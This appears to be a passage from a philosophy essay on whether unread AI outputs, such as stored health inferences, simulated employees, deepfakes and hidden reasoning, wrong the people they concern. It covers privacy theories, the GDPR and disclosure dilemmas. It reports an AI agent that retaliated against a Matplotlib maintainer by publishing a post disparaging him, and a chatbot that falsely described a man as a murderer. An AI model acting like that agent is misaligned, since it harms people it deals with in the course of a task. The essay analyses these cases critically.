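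The format of the file could matter too. If it records a 0.8 chance that she is ill, that is more like a degree of confidence than a belief, and the defence in *Belief, blame, and inquiry* doesn't cover it. If the system has entered "chronic illness: yes" and will never check again, it has come closer to closing an inquiry. Still, it would be strange if the company could avoid wronging her just by storing a probability instead of a "yes".

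Basu and Schroeder's question about apologies is useful here. If the woman found out, she would probably want the company to apologise for guessing at her health and keeping the result. Both are acts, so she could have a complaint even if Enoch and Spectre are right that beliefs never wrong anybody. But she would need some other reason to think that these acts wrong her.

Schroeder thinks a belief wrongs someone only if it is false and diminishes her. In one of his examples, a human resources manager suspects a young married applicant of wanting a job for its maternity benefits. Schroeder accepts that if the suspicion is true, it doesn't wrong her. It is also unclear whether believing that someone is ill diminishes her.

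Suppose a company's model labels 1,000 people as ill and is right about 800 of them. On Schroeder's view, only the 200 mislabeled people could have a complaint about the label's content. But most people would be more worried about the other 800, because the company now has true private information about them. People can therefore object to a profile because it is false or because it reveals too much, and making the model more accurate reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

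### A file that nobody opens

Complaints about what a profile reveals are complaints about privacy, and philosophers disagree about what it is to lose privacy. On an access account, a person loses privacy when somebody else actually gets information about her, while on a control account, she loses it when she no longer controls who gets it. Suppose a former lodger keeps a key to a woman's house and never uses it. She has as much privacy as before on an access account, but less on a control account, because it is now partly up to him whether anyone walks in.

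The unopened file is like the key. On an access account, the woman hasn't lost any privacy and can complain at most of the risk that someone will read the file. A defender of the access account could avoid this conclusion by saying that the company's software has accessed the information. But a spam filter scans every email a person receives, and few people would say that it knows their secrets.

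On a control account, she seems to have a complaint, since the company can now open the file whenever it likes. But she may have had that complaint before the file existed, because anyone with a good enough model could draw the same inference from her posts. Arguably, she lost control of the information when she published them, or later, when models became good enough. If so, the file makes only a small difference. A defender of the control account can answer that this difference matters, as an employee who would never bother to analyse her posts might well glance at a file that already exists.

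Chen and colleagues use a third account, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move in ways that fit the setting it came from. What fits depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is passed on. A patient can tell her doctor about an illness without losing any privacy, but the doctor violates her privacy by telling her employer. In case C, the woman shared pictures of her week with whoever follows her, and a company turned them into a health record. That looks like a violation even if nobody reads the record, because the kind of information, the recipient and the terms have all changed.

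| Account | Her posts are public and nobody has made the guess | A company stores the guess and nobody opens the file | An employee reads the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No loss | No loss, only a risk | Loss |
| Control | Arguably already a loss | Loss | Loss |
| Contextual integrity | No violation | Violation if norms rule out such profiling | Violation if norms rule out such profiling |

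Contextual integrity depends on norms, and the norms for AI profiling are unsettled. Chen and colleagues built a system that takes a person's name and employer and searches the web for more. They tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, 93 percent of them right, while human experts found about 15, all of them right. The researchers also surveyed 60 people, who rated conclusions that AI pieces together from several sources as more invasive than simpler inferences. But respondents disagreed about whether looking into public information invades privacy at all, with answers ranging from no invasion to a severe one.

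The objection that people constantly guess about each other is weaker against a system like this one. A neighbour who notices a pharmacy bag may wonder briefly and then forget, but she won't assemble 96 facts about everyone on the street. This difference helps explain why people might reasonably want a rule against systematic profiling, though it doesn't show that one already exists. The woman's complaint is much clearer if the company told its users it would not infer anything about their health, because creating the file would then break its word to her, whichever account of privacy is right.

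### Imitating a particular person

A profile of the employee in case D might rate her as likely to resign if she gets a new manager. A simulation of her can also answer a manager who asks why she would resign. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to simulate individual chess players, US Supreme Court justices and, in a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, 1,052 real people.

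Park and colleagues interviewed each participant for two hours. According to *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), Park's team then put the transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model answer as that participant. They could check the model's answers against the participant's own answers to standard surveys and choices in economic games. Other systems look up relevant passages in a person's old messages for each reply, or train the model further on the person's writing.

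Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitates one of the authors by looking up old messages from a ten-year archive, and tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. Each participant chatted with two hidden partners for up to ten minutes about something silly, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof, and then had to say which was the author. Participants picked the system over another friend pretending to be the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance.

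A simulation can sound like someone without accurately predicting what she would decide, and case D depends on such predictions. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies by another group, which built "digital twins" of people from more than 500 of each person's survey answers. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses correlated with the real people's at about 0.20 on average, so they accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation between people. A model that had no information about the individuals did only slightly worse. If the simulation in case D is no better, most of what the managers take as information about her comes from what the model has learned about people in general.

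### Testing treatments on a patient's model

A cognitive digital twin is a system that models how a particular person thinks in order to predict her, simulate her or act on her behalf (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, *Cognitive Digital Twins*, 2026). In the paper's first example, which is hypothetical, a clinic treating a man called Diego for depression and anxiety builds a model of him from therapy transcripts, clinicians' notes, prescriptions, sleep data from a wearable device and his phone use. Before changing his treatment, his therapists try out the options on the model, which Diego never uses himself. They might test whether a blunt message about avoidance would motivate him or deepen his shame, or whether he would take his medication more regularly if his family were involved.

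This could be good for Diego, since a bad message tried on the model hurts nobody. A surgeon who practises on a printed copy of a patient's heart doesn't wrong the patient either. Bonagiri and colleagues don't object to simulation as such, but they worry that if Diego says involving his family would be harmful and the model predicts it would help, his therapist may start to treat his disagreement as a symptom. The model could also be right for the wrong reason, for instance if it attributes missed appointments to low motivation when he actually has trouble getting to the clinic.

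They also point out that Diego might agree to let the clinic use his medical data without realising that it would run experiments on an imitation of him. They call an imitation built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent a "shadow twin". The simulated employee in case D appears to be one. A clinic has reasons to be careful with its patients, but an insurer could use the same kind of model to predict which patients will stop taking their medication, and a political campaign could use one to find out which arguments work on a tired voter.

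One argument is that harm can occur before any final decision, when people start to trust what a model's output implies about someone's mind. This is plausible if the output leads a therapist to see a patient as uncooperative, because that will affect how she talks to him. It doesn't follow that running the model harms him if nobody relies on the result.

### What a simulation adds to a profile

Both a profile and a simulation can contain private information, but a simulation also attributes words and choices to its subject. A simulated employee might tell a manager, "I'd quit if Tom became my boss," though the real employee may never have thought that. Kirkpatrick's interest in authorship seems relevant, since the words appear under the employee's name. But the managers in case D know that they are talking to software, and like most novelists who invent lines for a living politician, they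 don't pass the words off as the real person's own.

The managers would be wrong to infer "she accepts this" from "the model predicts that she would accept this". Accepting something means giving permission or making a commitment, and a prediction can't do either for her. Even if a model always predicted correctly what Diego would agree to, a clinic that relied on its predictions to treat him would be doing so without his consent.

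People can also use a simulation of someone instead of asking her. Considerate managers often imagine how an employee would react to a change before suggesting it, and nobody minds. But if the employee has a right to be consulted about her shifts, neither imagining nor simulating her answer satisfies that right. The wrong is the failure to consult her, and the managers would commit the same wrong by guessing or by not thinking about her at all. The simulation makes this failure more tempting, because the managers can feel that they have heard from her.

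A firm could also use the simulation against her in a pay negotiation, by testing offers on it a hundred times beforehand to find the lowest one it usually accepts. Suppose she would have held out for an extra £3,000 a year, but the firm now knows to stop at £1,500. She loses £1,500 a year without knowing why. Even someone who accepts the experience requirement can count that as a harm, since she has less to spend. The firm would not have learned her lowest acceptable offer from her ordinary work, and she had no comparable model of the firm.

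### Conditions for a permissible duplicate

John Danaher, who criticised Öhman's solution to the pervert's dilemma, and Sven Nyholm proposed a test for such systems in 2024. They call them digital duplicates, meaning partial recreations of real people that can act at least somewhat on their own. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, quote the principle and divide it into five conditions. Making and using a duplicate is permissible if:

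- the person has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use
- it has at least some small positive value
- it is transparent to the people who deal with it
- its makers take appropriate steps against harms and risks
- there is no reason to think that the situation calls for the real person

Case D fails the consent condition, and perhaps the last condition too, if the managers should have talked to the employee. It does well on two others, because testing a shift pattern before imposing it has some value and the managers know they are using a simulation. But the transparency condition protects the people who talk to the duplicate, so the managers can satisfy it without the employee knowing about the simulation.

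Failing the test doesn't show that the managers did wrong, because the principle gives a sufficient condition for a duplicate to be permissible, not a necessary one. Some duplicates that fail the test are probably permissible. A lawyer might prepare for a hearing by trying her arguments on a simulated Supreme Court justice without asking the justice. This seems as innocent as reading the justice's past opinions, which are public and were written for people to study.

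Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether a person can later withdraw consent to a duplicate, and whether there are some duplicates nobody can really consent to. An employee who is afraid of losing her job may agree to anything her employer asks. But if her informed consent were required, she would at least know that the simulation exists and could complain about its accuracy.

### When no decision follows

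Suppose the managers would have made the same decision without the simulation. It then made no difference to the employee's job, but the managers may still have formed a view of her from it. If the model made her sound disloyal, they may now believe that she is, and they see her every day. Doxastic wronging fits this case much better than it fits the file in case C, because here people hold the belief and have a relationship with her. On Schroeder's view, they wrong her if the belief is false, and there is a fair chance that it is, given how poorly the twins in the 19 studies matched real people.

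To remove this too, suppose the firm runs the simulation automatically overnight and deletes the results before anyone reads them. Case D is then sealed. The employee could still object that the firm imitated her without permission, but it is doubtful that people have a general right not to be imitated. Someone who dreads asking for a rise might paste some of her boss's emails into a chatbot and rehearse the conversation with it. Most people would see nothing wrong with that, even though she has imitated her boss without permission.

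The employee has a better argument if the firm used information she gave it for another purpose. Suppose she took a psychometric test because the firm told her it was for choosing training courses. If the firm then used her answers to build a copy of her, it broke the terms on which she gave them, much as Foot's anthropologist would have broken his promise by taking a harmless photograph. That would be a bare wronging, and it wouldn't depend on any new right over simulations. If the firm had told her it might do this and she had freely agreed, I think she would have little left to complain about. Her complaint would also be weaker if the firm had used only its own notes on her work, because it would have broken no such terms.

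Private individuals can break similar terms. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether someone who recreates a former partner as a chatbot, to keep some connection, would need that person's consent. Suppose a man does this with ten years of messages from a woman who has left him. He could reread the messages every night without wronging her, and a chatbot that only he talks to isn't obviously worse than imagined conversations. But if he uploads the messages to a commercial service, he also gives a company things she told only him. She would have good reason to object, even if the chatbot never worked.

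## Who does the wrong when no person chose or read the output

The man who uploads his former partner's messages chooses to do it, so if the upload wrongs her, he is clearly responsible. In case B nobody chose the accusation, and in case C no human has read the guess about the woman's illness. If these outputs wrong their subjects, somebody or something must have owed them a duty, and there are three candidates.

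| Possible wrongdoer | What it would have to know or foresee | What it would have to intend | What it would have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | That the prompt could produce such an output about a real person | The output, unless carelessness is enough | The prompt, and letting the system run |
| Developer | That the system will produce such outputs about some people, though not which people | Nothing about anyone in particular, if carelessness is enough | The design, the testing and the decision to release |
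| AI system | That the output concerns a person to whom it owes something | The output, for reasons of its own | The output itself |

### Whether an AI system can wrong anyone

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model can't be morally responsible for its output. Keshet holds that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action and regard the action as its own, which requires mental states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's "22°C" is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction, not a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are in the same position. A model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and a program uses those probabilities to draw one. The same prompt may produce an accusation of theft on Monday and none on Tuesday by chance, not because the model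 changed its mind. Keshet says the same of "reasoning" models, which may write several candidate answers and select the most frequent one.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but the argument that models lack commitments is less secure. Keshet describes training as learning to predict human text, with no use of the model's own output. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Reinforcement learning doesn't give a model commitments, but it does mean that part of the argument rests on an incomplete description. Describing how a model works also doesn't settle whether it has commitments, just as describing a brain as cells firing doesn't settle whether a person makes promises.

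Another common argument against AI moral agency is that AI systems aren't conscious. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that an entity could act intentionally, use moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons without feeling anything. Semler imagines a being that has no experiences but, after injuring someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers compensation. It is hard to say what feeling would add to its responsibility. But Semler doesn't think that using moral words correctly is enough, and denies that simple chatbots are moral agents. The AI agents of 2026 are much more than simple chatbots, so the argument leaves open whether they are moral agents.

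A more practical reason for doubt is that, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable standpoint of its own. If its answers condemn an accusation in one conversation and defend it in the next, it is hard to say what the model is committed to.

On the other side, the philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that agents built on language models meet three conditions for "functional" free will, which are roughly having goals, real alternatives and control over what they do (ZME Science, *Does AI have free will?*). But a toddler arguably meets those conditions too, and Semler points out that toddlers are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blaming AI systems can make sense because it serves many of the purposes of blaming people.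 They may be right, but it doesn't follow that the system owed anyone a duty. And in a sealed case, nobody is in a position to blame the system, so blame can't serve any purpose.

Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, worries that treating AI as a moral agent helps its makers dodge responsibility. That is a reasonable fear about how companies will talk, but an AI's guilt wouldn't make its developer any less guilty. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* gives the example of two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. Each is fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible. The case for counting current AI systems as wrongdoers is still weak, because they probably aren't moral agents.

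### The user asks for the output

The creator is the obvious wrongdoer in case A, since he asked for the picture and knew whom it showed. Kirkpatrick briefly considers a variant in which a lottery algorithm picks a woman at random from stores of public photographs and makes a sexual deepfake of her, and the creator never learns whom it shows.

Kirkpatrick uses the lottery to test whether the man could harm the woman by coming to see her as a sexual object. He concludes that this is hard to call a harm to her welfare, since the two never meet and the man has no dealings with anyone about her. She still has a complaint under his own theory, because the system used her face without her permission, and under Benn's, because the picture derives from photographs of her. The man's ignorance is a poor excuse on either theory, just as a burglar who chooses a house by tossing a coin still wrongs whoever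 lives there.

Other explanations of case A are worse. Rini and Cohen's idea of "virtual domination" concerns men who target particular women, and this man has targeted nobody. He may hold women in general in contempt, but that gives the woman in the picture no more of a complaint than it gives the women whose photographs the lottery did not select.

Suppose instead that a generator invents a face that happens to look exactly like a real woman in another country. Nobody used her photographs, so neither Benn nor Kirkpatrick would say that the man needed her consent. Yet the picture could be identical to one made from a woman's photographs, and he might not know which kind he had. Anyone who thinks the women's complaints must be equally good has to say that resemblance alone is grounds for complaint, which would also give a complaint to every stranger who happens to look like a character in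 a painting.

### The model invents the accusation

In case B the reader asked an innocent question, so he is unlikely to be the wrongdoer. He would be a more likely one if he had kept asking for the man's "worst crimes" until the chatbot supplied some. The developer has never heard of this man, but it knows that its chatbot sometimes invents things.

Kiener's theory of harm that nobody intended starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver must still answer to the parents by acknowledging his part, explaining what happened and assuring them that he took care, and that it would be callous to call the death bad luck and walk away. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they met the obligation. Applied to AI, this makes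 many people answerable. If an autonomous lorry kills someone, its engineers, testers and users may all have to answer for small contributions.

Kiener's theory would cover a chatbot whose lie makes somebody lose a job. It doesn't clearly cover case B, because the reader didn't believe the accusation and nothing happened to the man. Unless the accusation harmed him without his feeling it, the developer has no harm to answer for. The theory therefore closes the gap in responsibility only where there has been a harm.

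The developer didn't know the man existed, which might also seem to matter. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway employee carelessly pushed a passenger, who dropped a package of fireworks. They exploded, and a heavy scale further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. In *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, Slavny (2025) disputes the wider moral lesson people draw from the case, that one person can wrong another through carelessness only if he was at fault towards that person.

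In Slavny's main example, Ali sets off an explosion in a quarry where hikers often walk and doesn't bother to put up a fence. A freak storm blows in a paraglider from miles away, and the explosion injures her. Ali could not have foreseen her, but Slavny thinks he wrongs her, because he injured her through an act that was already negligent towards the hikers. It would be odd for him to feel only the regret of someone who had caused an accident innocently.

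The man in case B is probably more like a hiker than the paraglider. A developer can expect its chatbot to attribute crimes to the wrong people, and it can be at fault towards them without knowing their names, just as Ali can be at fault towards hikers without having a list of them. But the principles that Slavny considers for the paraglider all require that the victim be harmed, so they would not imply that Ali had wronged her if the explosion had missed her.

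Slavny thinks that imposing a risk can be wrong in itself. That would give the man in case B a complaint, but an odd one, because he would share it with everyone the chatbot might have accused but didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers ten million questions about named people a day and invents a crime in one answer out of 100,000. That makes 100 false accusations a day. If the wrong lies in the risk rather than the accusation, the developer slightly wrongs everyone it exposes to that risk, not just the 100 people accused each day.

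Suppose also that a cheap test would have cut the number to ten. The developer is then at fault for about 90 of the 100, but nobody can say which 90. Each of the 100 can say that proper care would probably have spared them, which looks like a complaint of their own. If the developer had already done everything reasonable, the remaining ten would have no such complaint. They could object that it should not have released the chatbot at all, but that would be hard to accept if the chatbot did a lot of good and almost nobody believed its accusations.

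### Policies that cover everyone

The company in case C decided that its system should infer the health of every user, and the system did so. The company didn't single out the woman, but she is one of those users. A landlord who hides a microphone in every flat before finding any tenants wrongs each tenant who moves in. If storing a guess about the woman's health wrongs her, the company can't excuse itself by saying it had never heard of her.

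Most developers are companies, so someone may also doubt that they are agents. Semler leaves open whether corporations are moral agents, but holds that if they aren't, it isn't because they lack consciousness. If a company can't owe duties, the complaint is against the people who approved the policy. That seems fair when one executive ordered it, but less fair when forty people each approved a small part and none saw the whole.

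### An agent writes and nobody reads it

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent then looked through his past contributions and published a post that attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition. Shambaugh says that no human was copying and pasting the text. The agent later posted an apology (Willison, 2026).

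Shambaugh and many others read the post, so ordinary harm is possible. Suppose instead that the agent had saved its attack in a folder and its owner had shut it down without looking. The owner had told it only to improve open-source software. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), an agent's independence hides the human choices behind its actions, while its lack of legal personhood prevents it from bearing responsibility itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that some agents may have no identifiable owner.

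If the owner was careless, it was in letting an unsupervised program publish things about people, and in this version the program published nothing. The developer is even less directly involved. So unless the agent is a moral agent, perhaps nobody wronged Shambaugh, and the folder would contain an accusation that nobody made. That is easier to accept than it sounds, since people usually resent an insult because somebody meant it. If the agent can't wrong anyone, its apology is also an apology only in form, and Shambaugh would have to look to the owner for a real one.

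A text can still harm someone when no person has read it. A recruitment program might find the post and lower Shambaugh's score, and he would lose a job because of the post. He would feel that harm, and Kiener's theory would make the owner, and perhaps the makers of both programs, answerable for it.

### Posner on machine reading

In December 2005 President Bush admitted that he had ordered the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without court orders. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, defended the computerised part of such programs. "[M]achine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy," he wrote, in a passage that Just Security quotes. He argued that a computer is not sentient, and that by sifting the data first, computers keep intelligence officers from reading most of it.

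If Posner is right, the woman in case C has no privacy complaint until a person opens her file. An American appeals court took a similar view of software that scans millions of emails for viruses or pornography. *Computer Processing and the Law* (2009) quotes that ruling, which the full court later set aside on other grounds. But the comparison with virus scanners is not close, because a scanner normally leaves no record of what anyone wrote, while the system in case C leaves a conclusion about a named woman that anyone at the company can open.

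Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005) agreed that computers aren't sentient and can't really do anything by themselves. But this seems to help Posner's critics, because if the computer does nothing by itself, then the agency that runs it is doing the collecting, and the agency is made up of sentient people. Posner's argument shows at most that the computer itself doesn't invade anyone's privacy.

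Müller (2009) replied to Posner with a dilemma in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* A machine that analyses private data either understands the data or doesn't. If it does, it breaches privacy, as a human reader would. If it doesn't, a human has to finish the analysis, and that person breaches privacy. Müller thought that computers did not understand, so he relied on the second case. That was reasonable at the time, because data-mining programs could only flag possible matches, and most of the people they flagged were innocent.

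That half of the argument is now out of date. An insurer's AI system could process a customer's posts, classify her as ill and raise her premium without any employee looking. If the system did this without understanding anything, neither half of the dilemma would apply, but the customer would still have a strong complaint.

Elsewhere in the paper, Müller argues more convincingly that a customer who lets a phone company store her call records for billing hasn't agreed to any other analysis, so a new use needs new permission. This holds no matter who or what does the analysis. It fits badly with his claim that nobody breaches privacy unless someone understands the information, which he should give up.

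A different reply is that machines can inhibit people even when nobody is watching. *People Can Be So Fake* (Calo, 2010) describes experiments in which people revealed less about themselves when a virtual person appeared on the screen, even after researchers had explained that no human would see the results. This is evidence against the idea that only human readers matter, but it doesn't apply to the woman in case C, because the effect depends on noticing the machine.

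### Drafts in a model's hidden reasoning

Many models generate intermediate text before they answer, and users often can't see it. Suppose a user asks about a local builder, and the hidden text includes the sentence "He may be the man convicted of fraud in 2019." Later in the hidden text, the dates turn out not to match, and the answer doesn't mention fraud. The user asked an innocent question and got an accurate answer, and the developer's system worked as it should.

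That leaves the AI system, and the builder has no complaint against it whether or not it can think. If Keshet is right, the intermediate text involves no deliberation, so nothing in it amounts to suspecting the builder. If the model does deliberate, it considered a possibility and rejected it. A detective who briefly wonders whether the gardener did it doesn't wrong the gardener. Even those who think a belief can wrong a person require a belief, and neither the model nor the detective settled on one.

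But the hidden text is also stored on a server, where the developer may delete it at once or keep it for years. If the developer keeps it in a log, the builder is in much the same position as the woman in case C, and any complaint he has is against the developer for keeping it.

A discarded picture is a harder case for Kirkpatrick, whose objection to private deepfakes depends partly on their being stable objects outside anyone's mind. Suppose a user asks an image generator for a picture of two real politicians shaking hands. The system makes four versions from their photographs. One shows a politician naked, and a filter deletes it before anybody sees it. The system has still conscripted her face. If a picture that lasts half a second counts as a stable object, Kirkpatrick would have to say that someone wrongs her even though the filter worked. Benn can avoid this result more easily, because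 her definition of pornography refers to an image's intended audience, and this image never had one.

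## Whether to tell people what was generated about them

The builder whose name appeared beside a fraud conviction in a model's hidden reasoning will probably find out only if the developer tells him. The same is true of the woman in case C. If an output wrongs its subject without hurting her, telling her may hurt her by making her feel humiliated or frightened, and she can't go back to not knowing.

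Someone who doesn't know about an output can't object to it, ask for its deletion or claim redress, even where the time limit for suing starts only when she discovers it. Whoever decides whether to spare her that knowledge often has something to hide. A company may be right that its customers are happier not knowing, but it would have reason to say so even if they weren't.

### Victims who don't know

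Police face this choice when they recover recordings of crimes and the victims don't know the recordings exist. Ost and Gillespie, in *To know or not to know*, consider adults who appear in recordings of sexual abuse they suffered as children. Some remember the abuse but don't know it was recorded, and someone abused as a toddler may not know about either. The police usually can't tell how much a person knows until they speak to her.

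Ost and Gillespie borrow from a debate about genetic tests. If a man tests positive for Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited disorder, each of his siblings has a 50 percent chance of carrying the gene, and some of them might prefer not to know. The usual argument for telling them is that people need the facts to run their own lives. Ost and Gillespie reply that this argument is secure only when a person has already said she wants to know. They rely instead on the legal scholar Graeme Laurie's idea of spatial privacy, roughly a person's control over what she learns about herself. Telling her something she didn't ask to hear intrudes on that privacy, though a good enough reason can justify it.

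Ost and Gillespie also doubt that appealing to rights helps here. The right to know and the right not to know would belong to the same person, and the police can't ask which one she wants to exercise without revealing that there is something to know. So Ost and Gillespie weigh her interests instead. In surveys about genetic information, people most wanted to hear about conditions they could prevent or treat. A victim who learns of an old recording can't use the news to prevent anything, and victims who know that such images exist suffer further distress because of them. Ost and Gillespie conclude that the police should not tell an adult victim unless she has already asked to be told. If a victim already knows about the images, they think the police should ask her in advance, with a counsellor's support, whether she wants to hear of later cases.

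They admit that this is somewhat paternalistic and that nobody had surveyed victims on the question. The evidence of distress comes from people who know about the images and from their therapists, so it can't show how many unknowing victims would want to be told.

Their answer also depends on the crime. They see a strong case for telling a woman that someone raped her while she was unconscious, because she may have caught an infection and could claim compensation. They see little reason to tell a man that a voyeur filmed him if the voyeur showed nobody the film and it no longer exists. Case A is closer to the voyeur case, except that the picture may still be on the laptop.

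### Telling Reynhard Sinaga's victims

Police in Manchester had to decide whether to tell a large number of men that they had been raped. Reynhard Sinaga, a postgraduate student, invited young men back to his flat after nights out, drugged them and raped them while they were unconscious. He was caught in 2017 when one of them woke up. According to BBC News' *Reynhard Sinaga*, two phones held about 800 videos of the attacks. Detectives traced more than 100 men, partly through phones and identity cards he had kept, and told each man that he was a victim. Crisis workers from a sexual assault centre went with the detectives.

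Almost none of the men who went to court had known that they had been assaulted. Some later found it hard to work or finish university, and some were suicidal. Planet Radio's *'Britain's most prolific sex attacker' jailed in Manchester* reports that two attempted suicide, and that none of the victims wanted to hear the details when the police contacted them. Sam Warner, who wrote a report on the psychological effects, told the BBC that people with no memory of an assault may instead have "the flashback to being told".

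These effects show how much harm telling can do, but they don't show that the police were wrong to tell the men. Sinaga claimed that the men had agreed to pretend to be asleep, so prosecutors needed them to deny it in court. Some men had woken up naked, sick and frightened, and wondered what had happened. Greater Manchester Police said that many victims "did not know for certain" until officers visited, which suggests that at least a few had suspected something.

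Keren-Paz thinks a victim's interest in not knowing counts for more when a conviction is already secure and another victim is unlikely to add to the sentence or to receive compensation. He uses Sinaga as an example, where the case for telling a man was weaker once the police had enough evidence without him.

After the courts allowed reporting in January 2020, worried men contacted the police, who identified 23 more victims, according to ITV News' *Sinaga committed offences against 206 men* (2020). Publicity let these men choose whether to ask, which a visit from the police does not. It could also reach men the police could not trace.

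### Confessing to a private picture

Keren-Paz would not hold a man liable for a sexual picture of a woman that he keeps to himself, but thinks that telling her about it might justify liability, even if the man doesn't threaten to share the picture or mean to frighten her. Keren-Paz leaves open whether her claim would protect her privacy, her reputation or her freedom from harassment.

Keren-Paz sometimes bases liability on the man's telling the woman that the picture exists and sometimes on her learning that it does. If the police find the picture while investigating something else and inform her, she has learned of it but the man has told her nothing. Holding him liable then makes sense only if he is responsible for keeping her from finding out about the picture, or if making it was already wrong. Keren-Paz could choose the first option, since he already thinks the man should be liable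 for a leak that was not the man's fault.

A man may come to regret generating a picture of a woman. If he has wronged her, he owes her an apology, but he can't apologise without causing the hurt that she has so far escaped. Confessing might mainly relieve his own guilt. I think he should normally delete the picture and say nothing, unless it may have reached someone else or she already suspects and asks him.

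### What data-protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leans towards telling people. It covers organisations that handle personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, but exempts purely personal or household activity. So it probably doesn't cover the man in case A, but it does cover the company in case C.

Under Article 14, an organisation that gets someone's data from another source must tell that person who it is, why it wants the data, what categories of data it holds and where it got the data, normally within a month. It doesn't have to if the person already has this information, another law provides for the collection, the data must stay secret for professional reasons, or telling the person would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of using the data. A company that has gathered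 posts by millions of strangers will probably plead disproportionate effort. If it relies on that exception, it must protect people in other ways, for example by publishing a general notice.

The notice only has to name categories, so "health data" would be enough. If the woman wants to see the guess, she can ask for a copy, and the company must usually reply within a month. She can then demand that the company correct false data and, in many circumstances, delete them. Correcting a guess is awkward because the company could say that "80 percent likely to be ill" accurately records what its model produced. But the GDPR also forbids using health data without explicit consent or another specific justification, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that this protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. So the file in case C may well be illegal whether or not she knows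 about it.

Compensation is harder to get. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings and inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party. The postal service never shared this, but he was offended when he learned of it and claimed €1,000. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must have suffered damage, but the damage can be non-material, such as distress, and need not be serious.

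Under this rule, the woman in case C probably has no claim for damages while she knows nothing. Once the company tells her, she may be upset enough to have one. So a company that cares only about its legal bills has a reason to keep quiet, even though doing so may break Article 14 and expose it to a fine.

These rules may change. In October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed a position on simplifying them. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data and that negotiations are still to come.

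### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who isn't a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. He has never been accused of a crime. But the answer got his home town and the number of his sons right, and the age gap it gave between the two boys was close to the real one. He complained to OpenAI and got a template reply, according to the complaint that noyb (2025), a Vienna privacy group, filed for him with Norway's data-protection authority.

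In the complaint, noyb argued that OpenAI broke the GDPR's accuracy principle. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. It didn't ask for compensation. noyb also argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office made no real decisions about the model, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since taken over. Twenty months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending, with no update since June 2025.

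A chatbot's false statement can be harder to delete than a file. In an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. ChatGPT can now search the web and no longer calls Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer, but noyb told AFP that the false information remains in the system (Dawn, 2025). The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots (*ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*). It adds that nobody can rule out that Holmen's earlier prompts influenced the answer without seeing his full chat history, though noyb says the chatbot's memory was switched off.

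Whether the answer was personal data is also a legal question. Jansen and Per Meyerdierks suggest in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether a statement seems factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen seemed factual, which should help him.

As far as anyone has shown, Holmen is the only person who received this answer. If so, all the harm that even a hedonist would recognise came from his asking. He was deeply troubled and feared that others might read the story and believe it. His fear was reasonable, since he couldn't see what ChatGPT had told anyone else. A right of access doesn't help much with that, because the company would have to search other people's private conversations for his name.

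### Three practices for the unopened file

Suppose the company in case C discovers that its system has been storing guesses about people's health. It could write to everyone who has a file, answer only those who ask, or delete all the files without telling anyone.

A letter could be valuable if the guess is right and the woman doesn't know she is ill. But most letters might be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 of a company's million users have an illness they don't know about. The system flags 80 percent of them and 5 percent of the 990,000 who don't have it. The company would send 8,000 correct letters and 49,500 false alarms, so only about 14 percent of the letters would be right. Sending them could still be worthwhile if a cheap blood test can show who is ill and early treatment works. If the illness is incurable, sending them is much harder to defend.

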